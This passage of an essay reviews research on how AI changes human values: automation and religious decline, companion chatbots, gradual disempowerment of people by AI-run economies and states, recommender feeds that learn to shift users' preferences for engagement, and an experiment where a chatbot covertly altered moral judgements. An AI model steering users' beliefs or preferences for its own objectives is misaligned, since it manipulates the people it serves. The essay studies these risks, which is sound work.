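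Some people hope for such a future. In Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on AI and the Workforce*, one respondent wanted to redefine work as care, crafts, teaching and volunteering, and to "decouple income from labor". Support for a basic income came mostly from younger voters and Democrats, but older Republican women were among those who wanted schools to protect the arts. Parts of this ideal appeal to people in both parties, but these comments don't show how many people share it or what they would do with the time.

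The panel studies of American adults give the idea some support. If most adults eventually return to settled dispositions, many of those who lose their jobs will probably keep the values they had. This reasoning doesn't apply to their children, who would form their values without ever expecting to need a job.

The hopeful case also depends on people having influence, not just income. Kulveit and colleagues describe "relative disempowerment", in which people stay rich by today's standards but have less and less influence over the economy. Marta might then have all day to help at the shelter but no say in whether it stayed open.

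### What happens when scarce things become abundant

Religion provides the most direct evidence that automation may weaken something people care about. People often turn to religion for practical help, such as when they are ill or short of money. Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* that robots and AI offer some of this help and seem to give humans almost supernatural powers. As help that once seemed beyond human ability becomes ordinary, people feel less need to ask God for it.

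Jackson and colleagues first compared 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, using surveys in which about two million people said whether religion was an important part of their daily life. This comes fairly close to measuring a value, because the question is about what matters to people. The importance of religion fell by about 3 percent per decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in countries with few. This estimate controls for wealth, population, mobile phones, access to electricity and attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion, which limits it to at most 49 countries. The pattern was similar across 110 American metropolitan areas, with religion declining by about 3 percent per decade in areas where the number of robots was growing fast.

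Industrial robots are a poor stand-in for AI, though, and places that install them may differ in other ways that weaken religion, such as how long people stay in education. To study individuals, Jackson and colleagues used a survey that followed New Zealanders from 2009 to 2020 and asked whether they believed in God, which is a question about belief rather than values. The odds of believing were 45 percent lower for people whose jobs were one standard deviation above average in exposure to AI.

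Much of that gap probably reflects who chooses which job. Among the 5,542 people who took part in at least six rounds, the researchers separated differences between people from changes within one person's career. Higher exposure was associated with 7 percent lower odds of belief when comparing different people, but only 2 percent lower odds when the same person's exposure rose. The study measured exposure by how important programming was in an occupation. Many programmers in those years did not work with AI, so the result may be about programming rather than AI.

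The other two studies covered shorter periods. At an Indonesian food factory that was introducing AI, 238 mostly Muslim employees reported how often they had dealt with it in the past week. Those who had dealt with it more often were less religious a week later, even after the researchers controlled for how religious they were at the start. In an experiment, 1,371 people read about three advances, either in AI or in other sciences, and rated whether the text strengthened their religious conviction and made them feel closer to God. Those who read about AI gave ratings 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale.

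The experiment does not show that reading about AI weakened anybody's faith, because one of the comparison texts explained photosynthesis, which may have made some believers feel closer to God. The factory study cannot rule out that people who were already losing interest in religion took to AI more readily. The five studies agree despite their different weaknesses, which makes a link between automation and religious decline more plausible, but the effect on any one person appears to be small.

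As machines make text and pictures abundant, people may also place more value on what remains scarce, including abilities they regard as purely human. *The invisible shift*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, describes research in which people saw creativity as "a kind of human signature in a digital world". It adds that AI tools already show surprising creative range. People who value creativity because they think machines lack it may value it less if they come to see machines as creative.

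### Truth and trust

In *Technology and moral change*, Danaher and Sætra (2022) examine how digital technology could both lower and raise the worth of truth and trust. People value truth and trust for their usefulness and for their own sake. True beliefs help people make plans, but many people also want to know the truth when it is of no use. Trusting a colleague saves the time of checking her work and also shows her respect. Danaher and Sætra assume that time and attention are limited, so people must give up some of one value to get more of another. Technology can change these trade-offs in four ways.

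The simplest way AI may change values is by changing how hard it is to obtain certain things. Faked videos and the volume of information make it harder to find out what is true, while social media make it easier to find like-minded people. Some people will then settle for belonging to a group and care less whether its beliefs are correct. Other values that support the search for truth, such as free speech and civility in argument, may also lose some of their appeal.

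Technology can also offer a substitute for trust. A visitor to a strange city used to ask a passer-by for directions and had to trust the answer. Now she looks at a map on her phone, which is quicker and spares her an awkward conversation. She relies on the map, but on the usual view she does not fully trust it, because a map has neither goodwill nor honesty. If reliable machines provide most of the benefits of trust, people may come to regard trust as unnecessary, and they would lose the respect that trusting someone expresses. Virtual reality could become a similar substitute for truth by letting people spend time in worlds that match what they would like to believe.

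By contrast, scarcity can make people value something more. Some people care more about truth when it is hard to find, and Danaher and Sætra point to online communities of "rationalists", who devote much of their time to avoiding biased reasoning. Asking a friend for advice could likewise become a greater compliment once a machine gives better advice.

Technology can change who controls access to a value. Danaher and Sætra call these people gatekeepers. If most people cannot recognise a faked video, specialists who can will gain influence, and everyone else will have to trust them. Blockchains, shared digital records meant to allow payments without a bank, may only transfer trust from bankers to the people who run the system. Losing control can also make gatekeepers behave better. Danaher and Sætra cite the sociologist Stephen Barley, who found that car salespeople became more honest once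 customers could look up prices online.

This account is useful for thinking of possibilities, but it can explain almost any outcome. If fakes became common, it could attribute a fall in concern for truth to the greater effort of finding it, or a rise to its scarcity. Danaher and Sætra reduce the problem by linking effort to the usefulness of truth and scarcity to its worth for its own sake, but they don't offer a way to predict which effect will be larger. They say they want to imagine plausible futures, not predict the future. They also point out that the effects on truth and trust may cancel out, because people who regard machines as sources of disinformation will be slower to rely on them in place of other people.

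### What companions may teach people to expect

People learn how far to trust others by dealing with them from childhood onwards, and Danaher and Sætra suggest that someone who often deals with social robots instead may learn different lessons. Kulveit and colleagues observe that few people can get limitless affection and patience from other humans, whereas AI can readily supply both. A person who gets used to a companion that never tires and needs nothing in return, especially one that also flatters, might find friends demanding. In time, such people might value loyalty less, or patience with someone else's bad moods.

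The evidence so far concerns wellbeing and dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which differed in the mode of conversation (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and the subject (personal topics, impersonal topics or anything the person liked). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and compulsive use.

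On average, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but they also spent less time with others. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes. People who used the chatbot longer each day ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, and those having a bad month may have talked more.

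The comparisons between randomly assigned groups are more reliable. For the same amount of use, people who spoke to the chatbot finished a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. These advantages shrank among heavier users, particularly with the neutral voice. Those who discussed personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also less dependent. A more humanlike chatbot or a more intimate conversation therefore does not always create more attachment.

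The average participant talked for just over five minutes a day, and 71.5 percent had never used a companion chatbot, so the trial is a poor guide to people who have had an AI partner for years. It also did not measure what participants wanted from a friendship or how much they thought friends owed each other. A later trial could measure this before and after participants use a chatbot, and compare their answers with those of people who had used none.

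### Governments and companies that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI system trying to seize it. Their six-step argument starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures mostly produce what people want, although nothing guarantees this.

The second step explains why they do. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on people. Shops sell coffee because customers have money, and customers have money because employers need their work. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can all refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may protect people even more than elections do, and that its importance is hard to see because it has never been absent.

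Third, AI could end this dependence, and with it much of people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that get most of their revenue from oil and can give their citizens less attention. The comparison has limits, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. New revenue may do less damage where citizens already have power.

Fourth, AI systems may follow existing harmful incentives more effectively than people do. Companies already test which content keeps people watching, and AI could search for addictive content much more thoroughly. Fifth, problems in one system spread to the others. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. This prevents poverty, but it gives the government economic power over its citizens and removes their economic power over the government. In the last step, people become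 unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps even to meet their basic needs, and this is effectively irreversible.

An ideology that ruins the community that holds it tends to disappear with it, which has limited the harm that bad ideas can do. If AI systems wrote and passed on most of culture, harmful values could spread without a thriving community behind them. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of a pattern spreading between machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies proved easy to prompt into similar behaviour. The example did not involve a change in anyone's values.

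The essay *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* challenges the assumption that it is bad to hand decisions to AI. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, they might decide better than selfish or narrow-minded humans, and so give people more effective control. The essay also suggests that people might be able to deal with problems as they appear. The end of wages would not have to leave people poor, since they could own shares and have AI advisers invest for them. But they would then depend more on the government to protect their property, because people who lost their savings could not go back to work, as they can today, if there were no jobs.

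In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of the original paper's authors replies that even AI systems that serve each person faithfully may fail to resolve conflicts between groups. Several small states in an arms race could each have a brilliant AI diplomat and still not reach agreement, because better diplomats might also find better ways to threaten one another. The author is unsure whether such conflicts become easier or harder to settle as everyone gets smarter together.

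Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that the argument leaves out most of what sociologists know about resistance. It includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and it describes a society that drifts towards disaster with hardly any opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps before it is powerful enough to replace them. The expectation of losing control to AI could cause upheaval by itself, just as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

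Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and automated police forces to make protest less effective. The disagreement is partly about whether people will resist while they still have the power to. The survey by Battiston and colleagues gives some support to each side. Among people who had read no political statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to act on automation and AI. Across the whole sample, almost 43 percent said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent did.

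### Speed, and what people would have to rebuild

The decline in religion is the only one of these changes whose rate researchers have measured over many years. At 3 percent per decade, the share of a country's people who consider religion important would take more than a century to fall from 70 percent to 35 percent. The chatbot trial lasted four weeks, and the experiments on redistribution measured opinions within a single session, so these studies are too short to calculate a half-time for values.

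Weak evidence suggests that the effect on religion may outlast its cause. In New Zealand, the job a person had held two survey rounds earlier predicted disbelief in God more strongly than their current job did. Jackson and colleagues infer that people may lose their faith through exposure to AI even if they later move to other work, which would be hysteresis. A simpler possibility is that people who chose to work with computers were already less religious. There is no similar evidence for companions, because the trial took its final measurements at the end of the four weeks and could not show what happened once people stopped using them.

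Lost skills may make dependence on AI harder to reverse than changed beliefs do. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people expect AI to take over a kind of work, so students avoid it and firms stop training staff, even if AI cannot yet do the job. The resulting shortage of skilled people then becomes another reason to use AI. Suppose a profession stops taking trainees when its members are spread evenly over 40-year careers. Half will have retired after 20 years, and all after 40. If the country then wants the profession back, it will have to train people without experienced teachers. Training a human expert takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power.

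Institutions would be even harder to restore, because they depend on these skills. To make a government rely on its citizens again, a country would need people who could do useful work, employers willing to pay them, and taxes on their wages. It would also need officials who understood the law well enough to apply it without AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By this standard, a heavily automated state could still recover if enough people knew how to run its courts and tax offices and had the power to take them over. The right to vote would not be enough, since people can keep formal authority after losing real influence.

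Jedlička thinks that such trends could reverse or split, with some countries adopting AI much faster than others. Places that adopted it slowly would preserve skills and institutions that others could copy. This would help only if people in the other countries wanted those skills and institutions back. Children who grew up in a society without jobs would probably see that as natural, as children in plough societies saw the division of labour they were born into. If they had secure incomes and plenty to do, they might have good reason not to take up paid work. If they had also lost their say in how their country was run, they could do little even if they changed their minds.

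## How recommendation feeds shift what people want and believe

Changes in work and institutions usually take years to affect people's values, while a social media feed can influence the same person many times a day and adjust to how she responds. A recommender system runs the feed by predicting what a user will respond to and choosing what to show accordingly. Computer scientists have used theory and simulations to study whether such a system can better meet its objective by changing its users, and social scientists have run field experiments to test whether real feeds change people's opinions. Almost all of this research concerns clicks, momentary interests or attitudes rather than values in the broad sense.

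### A forecast that changes what it forecasts

Suppose Marta opens a video app. A model predicts how likely she is to watch each video, and the app shows her the ones with the highest scores. This influences what she watches, and engineers later use records of what she watched to retrain the model, which then makes the next predictions. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes this loop as common wherever models make predictions about people.

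The records don't show what Marta would have watched without the app, because she could only choose from what it offered. If the model predicts that she will like a video, the app puts it near the top, which makes her more likely to watch it. The prediction then comes true partly because the model made it. A forecast can also make itself wrong. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that reports a clear road, which drivers then fill.

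In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a public forecast can still come true, because if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast, at least one forecast matches the outcome it causes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning, using the term in its title for prediction that influences its own target. In its example, a bank expects a customer to default, so it charges her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

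A hypothetical example shows the effect of retraining in such a case. Suppose a group of viewers would watch a certain kind of video 70 percent of the time if the model forecast 50 percent. Every ten points added to the forecast raises viewing by two points, because the app displays the video more prominently. Engineers observe 70 percent viewing and train the model to forecast 70, which raises viewing to 74. They retrain it to forecast 74, and viewing rises to 74.8. After a few more rounds, both the forecast and viewing settle at 75 percent.

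Perdomo and colleagues call such a model "performatively stable", because retraining it on the data it produces would not change it. Retraining reliably reaches a stable point only if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model and its errors have a suitable mathematical form. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which nothing people hear challenges what they already believe. The engineers would see that the model's forecasts were exactly right, but their data would not show that it had raised viewing.

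A model that forecast 83 percent would have an average squared error, a common measure of accuracy, of 0.183, slightly better than the 0.188 at the stable point, even though only 77 percent of viewers would then watch. The exaggerated forecast moves viewing further from an even chance, which makes each viewer easier to predict. This lowers the error by more than the overestimate raises it.

So a model can reduce its error by learning about people or by steering them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two as follows:

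PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))]

*φ* is the model in use and *θ* is its replacement. *D*(*φ*) and *D*(*θ*) are the data that people produce under each model, Risk is the average error, and PR is the error of the new model once it is running. The first term falls when the new model better fits people as they are now. The part in brackets falls when people change in ways that suit the new model.

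Accurate forecasts therefore don't show that a system has had no effect on its users. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally how to find models that influence the data they predict, yet whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes. Such influence isn't always harmful. For example, a doctor who predicts an illness hopes to make the prediction wrong by treating the patient.

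### How much a company could steer its users

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposes a way to measure how much a company can change its users' behaviour. It defines a company's performative power as the largest change in behaviour, averaged across users, that the company could cause by changing its algorithm. For example, if a new ranking would make half of all viewers watch ten more minutes of crime videos a day and leave the rest unaffected, the company's power over crime viewing is at least five minutes a day. An outsider can estimate this without knowing how the algorithm works or what the company is trying to achieve.

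In a simple theoretical model, Hardt and colleagues find that a monopoly has the most performative power, particularly if it can treat each user differently. Competition and alternatives to the service reduce that power, and two companies offering identical services may have none. A company with little power does best by learning what its users are already like, while a powerful one can profit from steering them. Real social networks are rarely interchangeable, because people's friends and followers don't move with them when they switch.

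Researchers choose which behaviour the measure covers, such as viewing time, so high performative power over viewing does not by itself mean power over values. The measure also captures the effect of one change at a time, while a feed can influence the same person for years.

### Why a longer horizon can favour changing the user

Suppose Marta's app can show her either cooking or crime videos. Her interest in crime is *p*, the chance that she watches a crime video when the app shows her one. It starts at 0.2, and her chance of watching a cooking video is 1 − *p*. Crime videos carry two adverts and cooking videos carry one, so showing crime earns 2*p* on average and cooking earns 1 − *p*. Each crime video moves *p* a tenth of the way to 1, and each cooking video cuts *p* by a tenth.

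In the first round, cooking earns 0.8 and crime only 0.4. The table shows what happens if the app always makes the same choice.

| Rounds | Total earned, always cooking | Interest in crime afterwards | Total earned, always crime | Interest in crime afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 4.18 | 0.12 | 3.45 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 6.86 | 0.09 | 6.89 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 8.70 | 0.07 | 9.58 | 0.72 |

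Software that maximises the next round's earnings always shows cooking. Over five rounds, this also earns more than always showing crime, but over ten rounds crime earns more. Showing crime earns less at first, but it turns Marta into a viewer who earns the company more later. Rewarding the software for total earnings over ten rounds and letting it try different strategies is enough to produce this result, without anyone instructing it to make her interested in crime.

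The short-sighted software also changes Marta, lowering her interest in crime from 0.20 to 0.07, but this is a side effect. Only the long-sighted software gives up earnings to change her.

Replacing the long-sighted software might not undo the change in Marta. After two crime videos, her interest in crime is 0.35, and the next crime video would earn 0.70 against 0.65 for a cooking video, so even the short-sighted software would keep showing her crime. This is a form of hysteresis, because what the first system did to Marta determines what its replacement shows her. The change is also quick, with a half-time of between six and seven rounds. But *p* describes only what she watches, and she might watch crime videos every night without caring more about security than before.

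### Incentives that engineers may not notice

Keeping software short-sighted may not be a sufficient precaution. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the data they later receive. They call an incentive "hidden" if a behaviour would improve a system's performance but its training method would never lead it to learn that behaviour. Changing the training method can reveal the incentive, even if the goal stays the same.

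One of their tests is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and adds a whole point in the next round, so a program that considers only the current round should never cooperate. Programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation became common, especially with many copies and frequent replacement. No single copy looked ahead, but copies that often happened to cooperate had higher scores, so more of them survived.

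Companies do something similar when they try out several versions of a feed and keep the one that holds people's attention longest. Hardt and colleagues list such trials as one way a company can take its effect on users into account. If a trial lasts long enough for users to change, the company may end up choosing a version that changes them in ways that make it money, even if each version predicts only the next click.

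Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, while readers who disliked the top article visited less often. Population-based training helped the recommender become more accurate sooner. It also made readers' interests change faster and further, but only once accuracy was above 60 percent. The simulation was designed so that interests could change, so the result shows that the training method can increase such change, not that real readers respond this way.

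The simulated site could also become more predictable by losing readers. If moderate readers leave a site full of inflammatory articles, the remaining audience is more extreme, though nobody has changed their mind. A shift in platform data can therefore look like a change in values when only the mix of users has changed. Field experiments avoid this mistake by following the same people.

### Estimating how a feed would change preferences

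Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that companies estimate how a new recommender would change people before releasing it. They trained a model on records of what a system had shown its users and what the users had chosen. From each person's history, the model infers their current preferences and predicts their next choice. It can then simulate, one choice at a time, what would happen if a different recommender selected the content.

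The experiment used simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly. It used 10,000 histories of ten choices each, three quarters of them for training. The simulated users tended to adopt preferences that the available content could satisfy more easily, an assumption taken from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Some preferences also made users choose more consistently, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards them.

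A recommender trained for long-term engagement shifted users' preferences away from where they started and made them converge. A short-sighted recommender had the same effect, but much more weakly. The long-term system achieved a higher engagement score, 7.49 compared with 5.71, but users were more satisfied only because their preferences had changed. Judged by their original preferences, the content they chose was worth −0.08 under the long-term system and 1.99 under the short-sighted one.

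The method for estimating these shifts was only roughly accurate. It estimated the value of the long-term system's content, judged by users' original preferences, at 1.28, when the true value was −0.08. A company relying on that estimate would have underestimated how much its users' preferences had shifted, although the method still correctly ranked the systems that Carroll and colleagues compared. They also used such estimates to penalise unwanted shifts during training. They acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that real people's preferences depend on much more than the content available.

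It is uncertain how far real recommenders act on such incentives. The essay *Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* argues that companies profit from predictable users, so their systems will tend to simplify what people want. For example, an AI assistant might score better on its own measures if its user always asked for a burger and fries. In a comment on the essay, one of the researchers behind the Carroll simulation objects that most recommenders just pick the item a person is most likely to click on now. That item is often clickbait, which may make people less predictable later. On this view, when everyone ends up watching the same things, it is usually a side effect that the system did not benefit from causing.

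The essay's author largely agrees but replies that economic competition can supply the long-term pressure that a single system lacks. Krueger's results with population-based training make this plausible, since selecting among short-sighted programs was enough to favour long-term gains. Companies have also begun to train recommenders directly for long-term engagement, and Carroll and colleagues cite work led by YouTube and Meta. But Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

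### The experiment on X

The field experiments test whether feeds change people, whatever the reason. In 2023, X, formerly Twitter, let users choose between two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. In the "For you" feed, an algorithm reordered these posts, left some out and added others from accounts they didn't follow. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

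The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and asked whether they used the chronological or the algorithmic feed. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. Some people in each group had to switch feeds and the others didn't, so the researchers could test separately the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

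Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made people's political attitudes more conservative. On an index combining policy priorities and views on current events, those who switched were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95 percent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky.

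Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these attitudes. The estimated effect on the combined index was 0.02 standard deviations. This comparison had three times as many participants as the other, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than towards the other.

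To look for an explanation, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the algorithmic feed and in the chronological feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average. That feed also had about 20 percent more conservative posts, about 3 percent more liberal posts, 27 percent more posts from political activists and 58 percent fewer posts from news organisations.

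The algorithm also affected whom people chose to follow. Among people who started on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7 percent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account after the seven weeks, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed. Most of the new interest was in conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as people who left it on. If the algorithm had led them to follow activists, they still saw those activists' posts in the chronological feed.

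These new follows are a measured example of the loop, because the feed changed which accounts users followed, and those accounts then helped determine what they saw next. They also set a lower limit on X's performative power, since changing one setting, from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, raised the share of users following conservative accounts by 3.7 percentage points. But the experiment does not show that making people more conservative helped the algorithm meet its objective. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests the change was a by-product of promoting posts that held people's attention.

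The effect of switching the algorithm on is better established than the reason switching it off had a different effect. The experiment randomly assigned people's feeds, but they had chosen their earlier feeds themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. People who had deliberately avoided the algorithm may have reacted to it more strongly than others would have.

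The researchers also never switched the algorithm on and then off again for the same people. They infer that the effect lasts by comparing two groups, one of which had used the algorithmic feed before the study began. A direct test would turn the algorithm on for seven weeks and off for another seven, and ask some participants to unfollow the accounts they had added. If those participants' opinions then returned to where they started, the effect would have lasted because of the accounts they followed, not because of a lasting change in their opinions.

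### The Meta experiments and the re-ranking of hostile posts

Before the X experiment, the best-known tests of political feeds had found no significant effect on users' attitudes. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* that these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less incivility and more posts from moderate friends. But over three months, the change had no significant effect on their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

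In a related experiment, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced how much people saw from sources that shared their politics. A third removed reshared posts. Neither changed political attitudes, according to the Niskanen Center's podcast *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

A later experiment on X did change how people felt about their political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that rearranged the algorithmic feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight kinds of content, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts that contained at least four.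 After three days with feeds unchanged, the extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others for a week.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers estimate that each shift equals at least three years of the recent trend in American polarisation, though both shifts are imprecise and the true effects could be close to zero. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but these differences had disappeared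 by the survey after the experiment. Nobody tested whether the change in warmth lasted beyond that survey.

Moving the hostile posts had no significant effect on how long people used X or how often they reposted or liked posts. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This is some evidence against the idea that platforms must spread hostility to keep people's attention. But a week may be too short to settle the question, because the more profitable choice can lose money at first, as it did in Marta's case.

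### How all the results can be true

The X and Meta experiments conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither found that switching the algorithm off changed political attitudes, and both found that switching between chronological and algorithmic feeds hardly changed feelings towards the two parties. The new result from X is the effect of switching the algorithm on, which the Meta experiments did not test because their participants already used algorithmic feeds.

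If the explanation based on followed accounts is correct, most of whatever influence the algorithm had already had on the Meta participants may have remained, because they kept the same friends, groups and pages. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether and so lost these sources too. Doing so reduced political polarisation in 2018 and seemed to reduce support for Trump before the 2020 election, though the second effect was not significant by the researchers' own threshold.

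A chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. In the Meta experiment, for example, Facebook users saw less uncivil language but more untrustworthy content. In the re-ranking study, Piccardi and colleagues instead targeted the posts they thought most likely to cause hostility and cut exposure to them by 91 percent. A large change to one kind of content can have an effect even if switching to a chronological feed does not.

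The platforms and the survey questions also differed. X in 2023 was an unusually political network under a new owner, and the survey asked about that summer's news, on which people may not have had firm opinions. Facebook's algorithm in 2020 may have had little political effect, even on people who were new to it. Only an experiment that switches the algorithm on for people who have never used it could show whether that is so, or whether the algorithm had already affected users before the study began.

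### What seven weeks can reveal about lasting values

None of the field experiments measured a change in values. The closest measure was a question in the experiment on X about which policy areas should come first, since a person who moves crime up the list may be giving security more weight. But this question resembles Inglehart's survey of national goals, whose results shift when inflation or unemployment is in the news. Seven weeks of posts about crime could shift answers in a similar way without changing anyone's long-term ranking of values. Piccardi and colleagues asked about personal values before their experiment, but not in the survey afterwards.

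Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. This suggests that the feed mainly strengthened or directed opinions that people were already inclined to hold. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), the University of St. Gallen's announcement of the study, suggests that political identities may take much longer to change than opinions on current issues. That is reasonable, but finding no change in identities after seven weeks is equally consistent with feeds never changing them. We also can't estimate how long opinions take to complete half their shift, because a single survey at the end doesn't show whether they were still changing.

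The panel studies of American adults suggest that most influences on attitudes wear off, as people return to a settled baseline. A feed is unusual because it keeps influencing people. If it pushed someone in the same direction every day, she could hold slightly different opinions for twenty years, even with a stable baseline. Her opinions would drift back if the pushing ended, but on X, ending it might require her to unfollow the accounts the algorithm had led her to. She might not remember which those were, or might no longer want to unfollow them.

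## What conversations and shared writing with AI do to moral judgement

A feed mostly selects from what other people have posted, whereas an AI assistant writes something new for each user and can answer her objections. It can influence a moral judgement in four ways. Suppose Marta asks an assistant about the petition against the homeless shelter. It could argue that she should sign. It could leave the decision to her but dwell on burglaries and hardly mention people sleeping outdoors. If she wants help with a letter to the council, it could suggest phrases expressing opinions that she comes to regard as her own. Or it could agree with whatever she already thinks.

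Real conversations mix all four, but researchers have run experiments that focus on each one. Most of these experiments measured a judgement about a single case or an attitude to a single issue.

### A chatbot told to change people's minds

In earlier experiments, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters on political issues when it had personal information about its opponent, and conversations with it led to a lasting drop in belief in conspiracy theories. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) cite both results in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* and ask whether moral judgements shift as easily.

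The 53 participants, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, had an average age of 23. Each read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral) and said how much punishment it deserved. They then talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

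For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act under secret instructions to change the participant's rating. It tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and picked a direction at random when the rating was exactly 5. It never told people to change their answers. To encourage leniency, it brought up matters such as the pressure on the wrongdoer and whether the harm was repairable. To encourage strictness, it brought up the duties of the wrongdoer's role and any lasting damage. For the other four acts, a chatbot without these instructions talked about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

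When the chatbot encouraged leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it encouraged strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, although this analysis included only 26 people. Ratings hardly changed after the off-topic conversations. Views on punishment also shifted a little straight after the conversations, but two weeks later they showed no overall difference from views after the off-topic conversations.

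Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not notice the attempt to influence them, but someone can notice persuasion and still like the persuader. The researchers do not report asking participants whether they noticed it.

### Whether the effect lasted two weeks

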